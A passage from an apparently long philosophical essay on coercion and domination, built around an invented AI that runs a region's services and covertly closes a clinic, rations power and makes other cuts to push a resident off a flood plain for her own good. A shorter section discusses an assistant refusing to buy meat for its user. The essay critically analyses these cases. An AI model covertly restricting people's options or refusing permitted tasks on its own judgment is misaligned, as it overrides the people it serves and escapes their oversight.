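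The rest of Hayek's description fits the AI closely. The coerced person still chooses, but the coercer has manipulated the alternatives so that the conduct he wants becomes the least painful. Hayek thought this could happen without violence. Someone can frustrate all of another person's efforts by putting endless minor obstacles in his path, and a horde of cunning boys might drive an unpopular man out of town. The AI has obstructed Rosa in much the same way, although it wishes her well.

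Hayek also says that coercion implies a threat of harm, and the AI never made one. But his first chapter gives another definition, quoted in *The constitution of statism* (2020), a post attacking the book on the blog Conjectures and Refutations. Under that definition, a person is coerced when someone else controls his "environment or circumstances" so that, to avoid a greater evil, he has to serve the other's ends instead of following a coherent plan of his own. This definition doesn't mention a threat, and it would cover closing a clinic.

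Whether the AI's aim of doing Rosa good clears it of coercion depends on whether her purpose is whatever benefits her or what she has set out to do. Hayek's explanation of why coercion is bad favours the second reading. People achieve most of their aims through a chain of actions, planned on the assumption that certain facts will hold. If somebody else controls those facts, the victim can still do her best at each moment, but her actions fit only the other's overall design. Rosa had arranged her life around a house, a doctor and a bus to her sister's. After seven steps her actions fit the AI's design, however much good it did her. Hayek also writes that the knowledge that people are harming themselves is no legitimate ground for coercing them, which implies that protecting someone from herself can be coercion.

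He even gave a reason to worry about suppliers who care about their customers. He argued that we are independent of the people whose services we need because they serve us for their own purposes and take little interest in how we use those services. If they sold to us only when they approved of our ends, we would depend heavily on their beliefs. A bus company that wants Rosa's fare will take her to the village as readily as to the city, whereas the AI runs the buses according to which place it thinks is good for her.

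Hayek's definition has a weakness, though, when someone only withholds a service. He normally refuses to call this coercion, but he makes an exception for a monopolist who controls something indispensable, such as the only spring in an oasis, and extends that exception to whatever a person most values. Hamowy, in *Hamowy’s Critique of Hayek’s Concept of Freedom*, objects that this would make ordinary bargains count as coercion. In his example, a guest cares enormously about social prestige, and a host will invite him to a party only if he agrees to wash all the silver and china. Rosa's power supply and clinic are more like the spring than the party invitation. The bus is harder to place, unless seeing her sister is one of the things she values most.

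### Unwelcome on purpose

According to the Stanford entry *Coercion*, Grant Lamond thinks the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing to do something *because* the recipient doesn't want it done. His account doesn't depend on whom the coercer ultimately wants to benefit. The AI closed the clinic for that kind of reason. If Rosa never saw doctors and never meant to, closing it would not have made her want to leave, and the AI would have looked for something else to cut.

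Lamond writes about proposals, and the AI made its cuts without proposing them. But he also counts direct force as coercion, and his reason applies at least as well to someone who imposes the disadvantage without warning. He thinks that intending to disadvantage someone requires justification, though he doesn't think justifications are especially hard to find. The AI's good aim could therefore help to justify the cuts, but it couldn't remove the need to justify them.

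The Stanford entry objects that some deliberate disadvantages need no special justification, such as arranging for a social rival to sit between two bores at dinner. Nobody has a right that other people never act to her disadvantage. This is a fair objection to Lamond's general claim, but it doesn't help the AI much, because Rosa loses her doctor and the rival loses only a pleasant evening. Anyone who thinks Rosa has no more cause for complaint than the rival needs to explain, in terms of rights, why she had no claim to the clinic.

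Mitchell Berman and Japa Pallikkathayil start from rights and duties. Berman argues that whether coercing someone with a threat is wrong depends on whether carrying out the threat would be wrong. Pallikkathayil similarly holds that a proposal wrongs someone if she goes along with it only because it proposes something she should have a right to veto, and that her consent is then invalid.

Suppose the AI had told Rosa that it would close the clinic unless she moved. On both views, we need to know whether closing the clinic would be wrong. If the AI is free to close it, its kindness isn't needed to excuse the threat. If not, the threat is wrong unless the AI's kindness makes the closure permissible. It is hard to see how it could, since Rosa's neighbours use the clinic too and most of them are staying.

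An example in White's *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2015) supports part of this view. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't finish his reports, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose the tyres than the job. The demand is the same and the forbidden threat is the milder one, so the moral difference must come from what she would be doing if she carried out each threat.

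But some threats are wrong even though the threatened act is permissible. A blackmailer may be free to reveal what he knows. White also imagines someone who threatens to destroy the only copy of his book manuscript unless another person goes out with him. He is entitled to ruin his own career, but not to use that threat to get a date.

White explains both kinds of case by how the coercer shifts responsibility onto the other person. When Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry, he makes it Brown's job to ensure that Green doesn't beat him up, which should be Green's job alone. An AI that announced its plan would do the same to Rosa. Whether the district kept its doctor would depend on where she lived, and her neighbours might start asking her to leave. She shouldn't have to bear that responsibility, and the AI's concern for her safety doesn't reduce it.

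White discusses a case in which a good aim seems to matter. Someone who knows that a friend is tempted to have an affair threatens, as a bluff, to have one too unless the friend resists. White thinks that if this threat isn't wrong, that is because the friend already had a duty not to cheat. Rosa has no duty to live in the city. She might owe something to the rescue crews who would have to fetch her by boat, but in that case the AI would be acting to protect the crews, and it should say so.

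His account applies less easily to the silent version. Once the clinic has closed, Rosa can no longer prevent the closure. Her burden begins only if she notices the pattern and realises she could save the next service by leaving.

### Subjection to another's will

An AI could stay within its rights and still do something bad to Rosa. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, defends the idea that the objection to coercion, as to a mugger's behaviour, is that it subordinates the victim. Michael Garnett's *Coercion*, which treats subjection to a foreign will as bad for a person whether or not anyone has wronged her, sets out when it occurs. For the kind of subjection that works through a person's options, he gives three conditions:

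- B does something because she believes it is her only way to avoid an outcome bad enough to pass some threshold.
- A has acted in order to get her to do it, by helping to make that belief true, or by giving her the belief if it is false.
- A's motives are not all ones that effectively move B as well.

The first two conditions hold for Rosa after step 7 if she leaves because she can't face the other options. The AI worked to make the city her only acceptable option so that she would move there. Garnett contrasts a man who warns a traveller about an unsafe bridge with one who sabotages the bridge to make her change her route. The seven cuts are sabotage, whereas telling Rosa about the floods would have been a warning.

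Benevolence could matter to the third condition. Garnett imagines giving a painkiller to someone in terrible pain who has no other way to relieve it, intending that she take it. She has no acceptable alternative to taking it, and the giver has brought this about by providing the pill. But both want her to take it for the same reason, to relieve the pain, so the will she is subject to isn't foreign to her. If the giver also wants to test a new drug and she doesn't share that aim, she is subject to a foreign will with respect to the testing.

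The AI might say that it and Rosa also share a reason, her good. But if reasons are described that broadly, every well-meaning bully shares his victim's. In the painkiller case the two people share a specific reason, whereas the AI wants Rosa to escape the floods and Rosa wants to escape a house with no doctor and unreliable power. Garnett's treatment of a charitable robbery victim suggests testing whether the person would have done the same thing without the threat. The victim hands over her money partly out of pity, and her pity is so strong that she would have given it anyway, so she isn't subject to the robber's will. Rosa would pass the same test if fear of the floods would have made her leave without the cuts, but then the AI had no need to make them.

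A good result doesn't remove the subjection either. In another of Garnett's cases, a prisoner has spent so long in jail that she dreads life outside. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her up unless she escapes. Escaping gives her far more options and may well make her life better, but the other inmate plainly coerced her.

### The same closures for two reasons

Two AIs might make the same seven cuts. The first makes them to save money. It predicts that Rosa will move, but it would make the cuts whatever she did. The second makes them so that she will move. Both leave her with options worth 4, 4, 3 and 6.

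| Account | Cuts to save money | Cuts to move Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek | Like a natural disaster | Coercion, if her purpose is her own plan |
| Lamond | No disadvantage imposed because it is unwelcome | A disadvantage imposed because it is unwelcome |
| Berman and Pallikkathayil | Depends on whether the AI may make the cuts | The same, unless the aim makes the cuts wrong |
| White | Nothing Rosa does can stop the next cut | She becomes responsible for the next cut once she sees the pattern |
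| Garnett | Circumstances force her to move | The AI subjects her to its will |

Hayek is the most explicit about the difference. He says that an act aimed neither at making a person do specific things nor at making her serve another's ends affects her freedom no differently than a fire or flood that destroys her house. Both aims are absent when an employer or supplier harms her by pursuing his own business. A benevolent AI has the first aim, getting Rosa to move, but claims to serve her own ends rather than another's.

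The two AIs closed the services for different reasons, so they will behave differently if Rosa tries to recover. Comparing only her options would miss this, since she has lost the same things in both cases. Suppose she and her neighbours hire a nurse and put up solar panels, which restore the 2 points she lost with the clinic and the 2 she lost to rationing. Her home is back to 8 and she decides to stay. The first AI has no reason to interfere, and may be pleased that somebody else is paying. The second has failed, and if it still wants her in the city it has to find something else to take away. Rosa can also argue with the first AI by showing that the clinic costs less than it thinks, but this wouldn't sway the second, which didn't close the clinic to save money.

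So accounts that separate the two cases reflect a real difference in Rosa's position. When the AI wants her gone, her efforts to keep her old life give it a reason to do more.

Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, questions whether intention should carry this much weight. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch hold that intentionally shaping people's choices imposes one agent's will on another, while unintended influences don't. Lichtenberg replies with the example of a cafeteria manager who has to put the food in some order, and whose customers will eat more of whatever comes first. Refusing to choose the order on purpose leaves the influence to chance, and Lichtenberg doesn't see why that should be better. An AI with a limited budget likewise has to put its clinics somewhere, and wherever it puts them, some people will move.

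This is a good reason not to object to every deliberate influence, but a weaker reason to accept what the second AI did. A manager who puts the salad first doesn't make the cake taste worse, but the AI's cuts work only by making Rosa's home worse to live in.

The difference in aim doesn't fully clear the first AI either. It knew the cuts would harm Rosa, and if they saved very little, it treated her badly. It might also be lying about its reasons. Or it might have wanted both the savings and Rosa's departure, with neither enough on its own to make it close the clinic. In that case her departure was part of the aim, and calling the closure a budget decision would be misleading.

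### Mill and Conly

Even if good aims don't stop pressure from being coercion, they may still justify it. Mill argued that a competent adult's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them. Lichtenberg sets out three of Mill's arguments and answers each.

The first claim is that each person cares most about his own well-being. Lichtenberg offers his mother as a counterexample, but grants that the claim holds against politicians and officials. It has less force against an AI that really aims at Rosa's good.

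Mill's second argument is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else. Lichtenberg replies that people deceive themselves, are overconfident, respond to how a choice is framed, and often don't know the facts that matter. Rosa may well know less than the AI about how often the river floods, but she still knows more about what it is like to live in her house.

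Mill's third argument, which he thought the strongest, is that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Lichtenberg points out that this can't support an absolute ban on paternalism, because interference might sometimes turn out well. At most it supports a rule against paternalism, on the grounds that we can't reliably tell which cases are exceptions. She suspects that Mill valued independence for more than its results, and he did call a person's independence in matters that concern only himself "of right, absolute".

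In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends laws that force people to act for their own good. She argues that people often choose badly by their own standards, and that a law can help them get what they want. She doesn't think the state should impose its own idea of a good life. Such a law must prevent something that really conflicts with people's long-term goals, it must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and no other method can be more efficient. She has written that if the government found trans fats to be bad for her and removed them from her diet, she would be "grateful".

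A follower of Mill can reply that this assumes a trustworthy government. Lichtenberg agrees that many people have good reason to distrust theirs, but says the problem remains even if the state only provides information. Almost nobody can assess pension plans or food chemistry alone, so people have to trust somebody in any case. Someone who supports compulsion can add that a law is at least public, so people know what it forbids and can campaign against it. The AI can't use that argument, because it never told Rosa what the closures were for.

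Conly's argument works well for trans fats because hardly anyone wants them for their own sake. People want pastry that tastes good, and a baker can make that with another fat. But Rosa can't get what she values about her house equally well in the city. Living there may be one of her long-term goals, in which case moving her would defeat a goal Conly wants the law to help her reach. The AI would have a stronger case if Rosa mainly wanted to live to see her grandchildren grow up and kept putting off a move she herself thought wise.

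Garnett reports a comparison by Stephen Darwall that explains part of the remaining dispute. A child who refuses broccoli has an interest in making her own decisions, which a parent can weigh against her health. An adult has the same interest, but she also has a right to decide. An AI that treats Rosa's independence as just one more part of her welfare therefore leaves out that right, even if it gives her independence a lot of weight.

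### If the AI is right about the flood

Being right would strengthen the AI's justification. By its own figures, it moves Rosa from an option worth 2 to one worth 6. But it could be right about several things. Rosa and the AI may disagree about how likely a flood is, or they may agree about that and disagree about how much risk a home is worth.

Suppose that correcting Rosa's factual mistakes would take 5 points off each of the three options that the AI thinks she overrates. Her home would fall to 5, the village to 3 and the town to 2, so telling her the facts would be enough for her to choose the city, at 6. If the same corrections took off only 3 points, her home would be at 7, the village at 5 and the town at 4, and she would stay, understanding the danger. The AI would still rate her home at 2, so their ratings would differ by 5 even though they agreed on the hydrology.

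In the first case, the cuts deprived Rosa of a clinic and achieved nothing that a conversation wouldn't have, so they fail both Mill's test and Conly's efficiency condition. In the second, the AI is overruling Rosa's informed decision about her own life. Mill would object whatever the flood maps showed, and Conly would have to ask whether staying really conflicts with Rosa's goals. The case for pressure is strongest in a third situation, where Rosa accepts the facts and thinks she ought to move, but can't bring herself to do it.

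Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty*. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back. Mill says this doesn't really infringe his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide. A flood that might come in any year is a risk of this sort, and the AI had time to show Rosa the records, since it closed seven services one after another.

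Telling Rosa about the floods would also have influenced her. Lichtenberg retells a case from the lawyer William Simon, whose client, Mrs Jones, had to decide whether to accept a plea deal after a minor traffic accident. Simon listed the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and ended by saying it "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse it. A more experienced colleague went over the same considerations in a different order, with slightly more about the remote chance of jail, and she accepted. The AI could tilt its account of the floods in the same way. But Mrs Jones could change her mind after hearing a second opinion, whereas a second opinion about the floods wouldn't give Rosa her clinic back.

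Information may also have too little effect. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which researchers showed people in remote Ethiopian villages short documentaries about others in the region who had worked their way out of poverty. Six months later the viewers had higher aspirations, saved more and sent more children to school, but the effects on behaviour were small. If the AI showed Rosa a film about a family who had left the flood plain and were happy, it might not persuade her to move. That would give the AI a reason to try something stronger only if Rosa had not taken in the danger, and she might instead have believed the film and still preferred her house.

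### Gratitude afterwards

A year after the move, Rosa may thank the AI. The AI could treat her thanks as retroactive consent, or as proof that it was right about what was good for her.

Consent given afterwards can't replace prior consent. Rosa could have refused beforehand, and that would have protected her if the AI respects refusals. By thanking the AI afterwards, she can only forgive what has already happened. She may also be thanking it for the result and not for the method. She could be glad to live in the city and still think that nobody should have closed her clinic to get her there.

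Her gratitude is strong evidence that the move was good for her only if people are much less likely to be grateful for a move that didn't benefit them. Suppose an AI has moved 100 people, and 50 of them are better off by the standards they held before the move. A year later, 45 of those 50 are grateful. If only 10 of the other 50 are grateful too, a grateful person has a 45 in 55 chance of being better off, or about 82 per cent. But if 40 of the others are grateful, the chance is 45 in 85, or about 53 per cent, which is barely higher than the 50 per cent chance for anyone in the whole group.

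The AI's pressure is likely to raise that number. Rosa will probably remember the house as it was at the end, worth 4, with no doctor and the power going off, so the city at 6 will look good by comparison. The AI should ask her to compare the city with the house at 10, but she may no longer remember that clearly. She will also have made friends in the city and got used to it. Lichtenberg points out that what people want depends partly on the choices in front of them. If Rosa had stayed, with the clinic open, she might have been just as grateful to an AI that had left her alone.

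Garnett sees a related danger in his third condition, which excuses A when A and B share a motive. In a footnote he adds that B's motive mustn't be the intended or foreseen effect of earlier subjection through manipulation or indoctrination. Otherwise an AI could frighten Rosa with flood footage until she shared its reason for moving her, then claim it had only helped her do what she wanted. Gratitude needs the same restriction, because an AI that counted thanks as permission would have a reason to manipulate people until they thanked it.

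Her gratitude would be better evidence if it came from something the AI didn't control, such as a flood that destroyed her old street the next winter. She would learn something about the river, but one flood can't show that the AI had estimated the risk correctly, and it wouldn't show that she would have ignored a warning.

Conly's gratitude for the removal of trans fats is different, because she expresses it in advance and about a policy she understands. An AI could ask for the same kind of advance approval. While all her options are still open, Rosa might tell it to push her if she ever keeps delaying a move she has decided on. If she has said nothing like this, the AI can only guess what she would agree to if she knew the facts and thought clearly. That guess is easy to rig, because if "thinking clearly" includes giving the floods as much weight as the AI does, the imaginary Rosa will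 agree to whatever the AI proposes. Lichtenberg notices a similar slide, which starts with the fair observation that people have conflicting desires and ends with theories about what they "really" want.

The AI could check its guess about what an informed Rosa would do by looking at her neighbours. Some of them have presumably read the flood records, and nobody has closed anything to influence them. If most of these neighbours have left, the AI has some evidence that Rosa would leave too, and likewise if most have bought sandbags and stayed.

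## Power over another person's options

Rosa's sister may want her to leave the flood plain as much as the AI does. She can plead with Rosa or send her articles about floods, but unlike the AI, she can't close a clinic or ration electricity. Some philosophers think this difference in power matters more to coercion than the wording of a proposal or how bad the options look to the person choosing.

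### Coercion as enforcement

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, returns to an older view that starts from the coercer, while Nozick and most later writers start from the person under pressure. On the older view, a coercer has far more power than the other person, often because he has deliberately built it up, and he uses it to constrain what she can do.

Anderson describes the power to stop someone from doing a wide range of things, whether or not she cooperates. Killing, shackling or imprisoning a person stops nearly everything she might do, and drugging or stunning her has a similar effect for a shorter time. He extends the idea to exile and to denying someone food, shelter or tools. The milder methods usually depend on the harsher ones. For example, an order denying a man food achieves little unless someone guards the shops where he could take it.

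A threat is only one way to use power over another person's options. A gunman who demands a wallet threatens to stop his victim from doing anything else unless the victim hands it over. But a jailer who locks a cell door coerces the prisoner without proposing anything. The law can even coerce people who feel no pressure. Anderson says few people in Western countries weigh the pleasures of opium against the penalties, because the state has made smoking it so impractical that they rarely consider it.

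This would close the gap in Nozick's definition. If an AI can shut down large parts of Rosa's life and uses that power to get her to act as it wants, it coerces her whether or not it announces the cuts first.

Anderson doesn't ask whether a proposal makes Rosa better or worse off, so he needs no baseline, and it doesn't matter whether we start with her home at 10 or at 4. In the central cases he needs no moral premise either, because we can see that one person is using force to constrain another before we decide whether that is justified. For example, a woman who holds off an attacker with a gun may be coercing him and be right to do so.

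*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* gives a reason to define coercion in morally neutral terms. Suppose a private group with excellent aims starts enforcing them on its neighbours. The state may stop the group even if the group's aims are better than the state's own. To explain why, we need a word for the group's method that applies whatever its aims are. A benevolent AI could be in the same position as the group. Anderson accepts that paternalists can coerce people and sometimes be right about what is good for them.

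He also explains why this kind of power is more worrying than deception. A false flood warning might frighten Rosa as much as a threat would, but she could check it with a hydrologist. Somebody who can disable her can usually block her countermeasures too. Giving in doesn't free her from that power and may strengthen it. If the city is in the same region, Rosa will depend on the same AI after she moves, and it will have learned that closing things works.

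### Clinics, loans and electricity

Does control over Rosa's services give the AI this kind of power? Anderson thinks a refusal to trade is usually just an inconvenience, because the customer can go elsewhere. The refusal is more serious when one supplier, or a few acting together, controls something people need for most of what they do. His examples include land, housing, banking, education, medical care and employment. In a note he adds the power to exclude someone from credit and payment services, especially when only a few institutions hold it.

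Four of the AI's seven steps involve things on his list: the clinic, the farm loans, the rents and the job office. The list doesn't include electricity, but a modern household can do very little without it. The bus and the insurance are weaker examples.

A sceptic could reply that the AI took little from Rosa, far less than if it had shackled her. It rationed her electricity without cutting it off, and in a house worth 4 she can still cook, work and see her friends.

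Anderson's discussion of parking fines suggests an answer. Some private associations penalize their members much more heavily than the state penalizes bad parking. But a member who no longer cares about the association can ignore its penalty, whereas the state can keep raising the penalty for a driver who ignores a fine, until he can hardly do anything. Anderson thinks this power makes even a small fine coercive. So when the AI closes the clinic, we should also ask what it can do if Rosa stays. It can raise the price of her insurance, then end her bus service, then ration her electricity. If the AI closed the clinic to get her to move, it was coercing her from step 1, and we don't have to add up the later losses to say so.

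The AI has the same power when it changes a bus timetable to save fuel. This isn't coercion on Anderson's account, which covers only activities that aim to constrain or alter what others do. So we still have to find out why the AI acted, which may be no easier than finding a baseline.

Anderson's treatment of officials also makes it harder to avoid moral premises here. He says an official who does only what her role requires is not herself coercing anyone, though the state may be coercing people through her. If she uses her powers at her own discretion or for her own ends, we can regard her as using coercive power. So if the region's law required the AI to clear the flood plain by withdrawing services, the region coerced Rosa through the AI. If the law required only that the AI run good clinics, and the AI chose on its own to use them to move her, the AI coerced her. Anderson grants that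 it may take a normative judgement to decide whether an official is using her powers arbitrarily. He calls this a special case, but it would be the usual case for an AI that gets all its power from running public services.

### Option-switches and bargaining power

Feinberg's account is mostly about the pressure a person feels, but his image of the option-switches also sets a condition on the coercer. According to *Coercion*, the coercer must have "actively intervened" in the other person's options to get control of the switches.

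The AI controlled Rosa's switches before it took any interest in where she lived, because the region had put it in charge of the services. Feinberg's condition makes more sense if using a switch against someone counts as intervening, in which case the AI intervened seven times. A strict reading might clear the AI because it already had control, but a prison governor also receives his keys from somebody else and can still coerce the prisoners.

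Joan McGregor (1988–89) puts less weight on how the stronger party came to be stronger. She thinks that asking whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off ignores the power relationship. On her account, the weaker party must depend on the stronger one, for instance because she has nobody else to deal with, and the stronger party must have influence over whether something seriously bad happens to her, such as losing her health or security. The stronger party coerces her if it takes advantage of this position.

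Rosa depends on the AI for electricity and a doctor, and losing them could damage her health. McGregor's account could also apply to the city landlord who charged her double, although the landlord did nothing to make her other options worse. He might be coercing her if he owned the only flat available and she would otherwise spend the winter on the flood plain without a doctor. If ten other landlords had flats available, he would be charging a high price but not coercing her.

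It is hard to say what counts as taking advantage. The only surgeon in the region also has patients who depend on her and may die without her, but she doesn't coerce them by charging her normal fee. The AI doesn't profit from Rosa, but it uses her dependence to get her to make a decision she would otherwise refuse to make, and this seems close enough to what McGregor has in mind.

### The kind master

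On the day before the first cut, Rosa's home is worth 10 and the AI has no plans for her, so it isn't coercing her on any of these accounts. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican idea of freedom, would still say something is wrong, because the AI can close the clinic whenever it likes.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces this idea to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a master. A kind master might let his slave do as he pleased, but the slave was still unfree. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but lets her say what she likes at election time. She has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks only with the employer's permission. In Pettit's terms, an agent dominates someone in a choice if it can interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will.

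For Pettit, interference means removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Making an option worse can count as replacing it. He treats two versions of an option as different options only if the difference matters to the person choosing or is conventionally thought to matter. By that rule, Rosa's home with a clinic nearby is a different option from her home without one, but the bus station without a vending machine is probably the same option as before. All seven cuts were interference even though the AI never threatened her, and it can't defend itself by pointing out that all four places are still open to her.

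Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, the choices people need in their society to flourish. His examples include moving home and getting access to material resources. People should be secure enough in these choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Rosa would fail this "eyeball test" if the AI also ran her clinic and that gave her good reason to keep quiet about its mistakes.

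Coercion is an act, whereas domination is a position of power over someone. An AI that never closes any of Rosa's options can therefore dominate her without coercing her. There can also be coercion without domination. Suppose the people on the flood plain make an evacuation law that they can challenge individually in court and repeal together. The police may coerce a man who refuses to leave, but he isn't simply at their mercy. Dzoba explains in *Guarding Against Imperium* that Pettit introduced the idea of "counter control" partly to show how interference without domination is possible.

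The two complaints also call for different remedies. The AI can stop coercing Rosa by leaving her alone, but deciding to be kind wouldn't end its domination of her. Even a promise to keep the clinic open would help only if somebody could hold the AI to it.

### What anyone could do

If the mere possibility of interference makes a person unfree, then nobody has ever been free. Rosa's neighbour could let down her tyres tonight, and the whole village could band together to drive her out. Niko Kolodny makes an objection of this kind in *The Pecking Order* (2023), and Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, calls the view he is attacking "Possibilist". *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a paper on race, gender and domination, reports a related objection from people who define freedom as non-interference. They say that the probability of interference is what matters.

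Pettit answers that people need adequate rather than absolute security. They can relate to one another as equals even without protection from trivial penalties, and social norms or the fear of losing other people's respect may restrain the powerful where the law doesn't. Rosa's neighbour has to consider both her lawyer and what the village thinks of him. *Preserving Republican Freedom* adds that republicans can also care about probability, since they want institutions that make protection from interference as probable as possible.

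In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Dorothea Gädeke argues that defining domination as a mere capacity to interfere risks making the idea far too broad. According to Icardi, she thinks such a capacity is domination only if it rests on a structural imbalance of power. An AI that runs a whole region's services has that sort of power, but a mugger who happens to catch someone alone in a park may not.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, thinks this correction gives up the original idea. He calls concern about domination an "unstable amalgam" of a concern with protecting people from invasion and a concern with social hierarchy. In his view, Gädeke has separated out the second and is really writing about hierarchy.

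Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, which has the odd result that an AI could control every service Rosa uses without being her superior. She could complain about the officials who controlled the AI, if they had power over her and she had none over them. If nobody controlled it, she would need a different complaint, such as that it had deprived her of what she needs for a fulfilling life. Pettit's definition fits her situation more easily because it applies to agents in general, and an AI that makes and carries out plans could presumably be one.

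The objection from mere possibility works against a careless definition of domination, but it should not reassure anyone who lives under a benevolent AI. The neighbour probably won't touch Rosa's tyres, and she can take him to court if he does. Without some outside check, nothing similar restrains the AI, and its kindness doesn't make interference unlikely. It values her home far less than she does, and because it cares about her, this disagreement gives it a reason to interfere that an indifferent AI wouldn't have.

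### An assistant that won't buy meat

A refusal can also restrict people's options. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine a personal AI assistant that won't buy meat because that would break its ethical rules. They ask whether experts should choose such rules or everyone the AI affects should have a say. One argument for giving everyone affected a say is that otherwise some people would illegitimately coerce others through the AI.

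Steingrüber and Baum separate coercion from authority. Someone with authority can give people reasons to act by issuing commands. The assistant restricts what its user can do without commanding them to give up meat, just as a self-driving car that refuses to speed restricts its passenger without ordering them to slow down. This idea of coercion is broader than getting someone to act by threat or force. They add that if anyone is coercing the user, it is primarily whoever set the rules, and the AI is only the means. They compare this to an abusive relationship in which one partner limits what the other can do with her bank account.

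Whether the refusal coerces the user depends on what else he can do. If he can easily switch to an AI with different rules, or buy the meat himself, nobody has coerced him. Steingrüber and Baum compare him to someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food, or whose bowling club has a dress code. But if this assistant has become the standard way to shop, whether by law or in practice, he may be unable to get meat without great difficulty. Then the people who set its rules may be coercing him.

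So a refusal that was harmless while the assistant had competitors could become coercive after they closed. Even with ten assistants to choose from, a user would have no practical way to buy meat if all ten refused to buy it and they had become the only practical way to shop. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against AI systems whose values are too uniform, as well as against monopolies.

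Their test works better for refusals than for what happened to Rosa. The assistant leaves the butchers alone. If it also got the bank to stop lending to them, the assistant's makers could hardly answer complaints by saying people were free to shop elsewhere.

Suppose the assistant does coerce its users. A democratic decision about its rules might justify this. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, and nobody can prove which rules are right, so giving everyone a say could provide a political justification where there is no theoretical one. Steingrüber and Baum say that anyone who prefers democracy to experts on this ground has to establish four claims:

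- people can coerce users through an AI's rules;
- this coercion would be unjustified;
- a democratic procedure would justify it;
- an approach based on experts couldn't prevent the illegitimate coercion.

They find problems with all four. For example, experts might justify their choice by a decision rule for moral uncertainty, which gives each rival moral theory a weight, scores each action under every theory and picks the action with the highest weighted total. Democratic procedures rest on values too, such as equality, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. If everyone can agree only on a few minimal rules, somebody has to add the rest, which brings back the threat of coercion. Experts can also avoid coercion by making sure that people can always choose between AIs with different values.

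Steingrüber and Baum suggest that some settings may need both expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly, but they leave open which questions should go to experts and which to the public.

A vote might not help Rosa much. If most people in the region live in the city and would rather not pay for flood rescues, they could vote to clear the flood plain, and Rosa would lose her clinic even though she had voted.

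### A rival and an appeals body

Two changes to Rosa's case show what exit and appeal can each do for her. Both start after step 7, when her home and the village are worth 4, the town 3 and the city 6.

In the first variant, a rival provider offers flats in the town at the old rents and opens a new job office there. The town is worth 7 again, so Rosa moves there. She ends up 3 points below where she started instead of 4, and the AI doesn't get her to the city.

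In the second case, there is no rival, but an independent appeals body can reverse any of the AI's steps. If the appeals body reopens the clinic, the value of staying home rises to 6, equal to that of moving to the city. If it also ends the power rationing, the value of staying home rises to 8, and she stays.

| Account | A rival restores the town to 7 | An appeals body can reverse any step |
|---|---|---|
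| Anderson | The AI can still constrain her at home, but can't leave her with only the city | The AI can't enforce a cut that the body reverses |
| Feinberg | The AI no longer controls all the switches | The body can reset every switch |
| McGregor | Rosa has somebody else to deal with | She still depends on the AI, but it doesn't have the last word |
| Pettit | The AI can still interfere at will with her home | The AI can no longer interfere at will |
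| Steingrüber and Baum | The AI doesn't coerce her into the city, but may still coerce her out of her home | She has no new provider, but may get her old options back |

The rival gives Rosa a better place to go, but she still can't keep her home. By Steingrüber and Baum's test, she isn't free to go on living as she did, because nobody else is offering to run a clinic on the flood plain. On Anderson's account, if the rival was there from the start, the AI never had the power to leave her with only one good option. If the rival arrived after step 7, the AI had already used that power, and Anderson doesn't require coercion to succeed.

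The rival must also be independent of the AI. If it buys electricity from the AI or needs a licence from it, the town is worth 7 only for as long as the AI allows. Even if the rival is independent, Pettit would ask what stops it from doubling the rent once Rosa has moved in. She could threaten to leave again, but moving is expensive and she has already paid for it once.

The appeals body makes the biggest difference on Pettit's account, even if Rosa never uses it, because the AI would have known before step 1 that it might have to defend closing the clinic to someone who could overrule it. For Anderson, much would depend on whether the body could act in time. He asks why the victim of any threat can't turn to the police or the courts, and a body that took two years to hear a case would do little to help Rosa over the winter.

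The body would also need to be able to consider all the steps together. Otherwise the AI could defend each cut by arguing that reversing it alone wouldn't improve Rosa's best option. An appeal gives Rosa a hearing about her own case without giving the public any say in the AI's values, so it doesn't provide the democratic justification that Steingrüber and Baum discuss.

Rosa might not win every appeal. Suppose the body finds that the new insurance price matches the flood risk, so it lets step 2 stand and reverses the other six. Her home is then worth 8 instead of 10, and she may think the body got it wrong, but whether she can live there no longer depends on the AI's permission.

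## Evidence from well-meant pressure in psychiatric care

Psychiatry is probably the best-studied human parallel to Rosa's invented case. Researchers have been asking psychiatric patients how coerced they felt since the early 1990s. A psychiatrist usually wants her patient to get better and has power over much more than his medicine, but she often needs his agreement, because the law lets her treat people against their will only under certain conditions.

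*When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, a philosophical article about hospital care, describes the power professionals have over patients. Patients often depend on them for help with housing, work and benefits as well as treatment. Professionals can also use formal coercion, meaning legally regulated measures such as involuntary admission, forced treatment and physical restraint. In a study of 100 people recently admitted to a hospital in South London, two-thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they could leave.

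Psychiatric researchers call pressures that fall short of these measures *informal coercion*. Many researchers include ordinary persuasion, so much of what the term covers involves neither threats nor force.

### The ladder

In 2008 the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked these pressures, and researchers still use their ranking. The right-hand column applies it to Rosa.

| Rung | What the clinician does | What the AI could do |
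|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives reasons for the treatment | Show Rosa the flood records |
| Interpersonal leverage | Lets the patient know that refusing will disappoint her | Tell Rosa it would be disappointed if she stayed |
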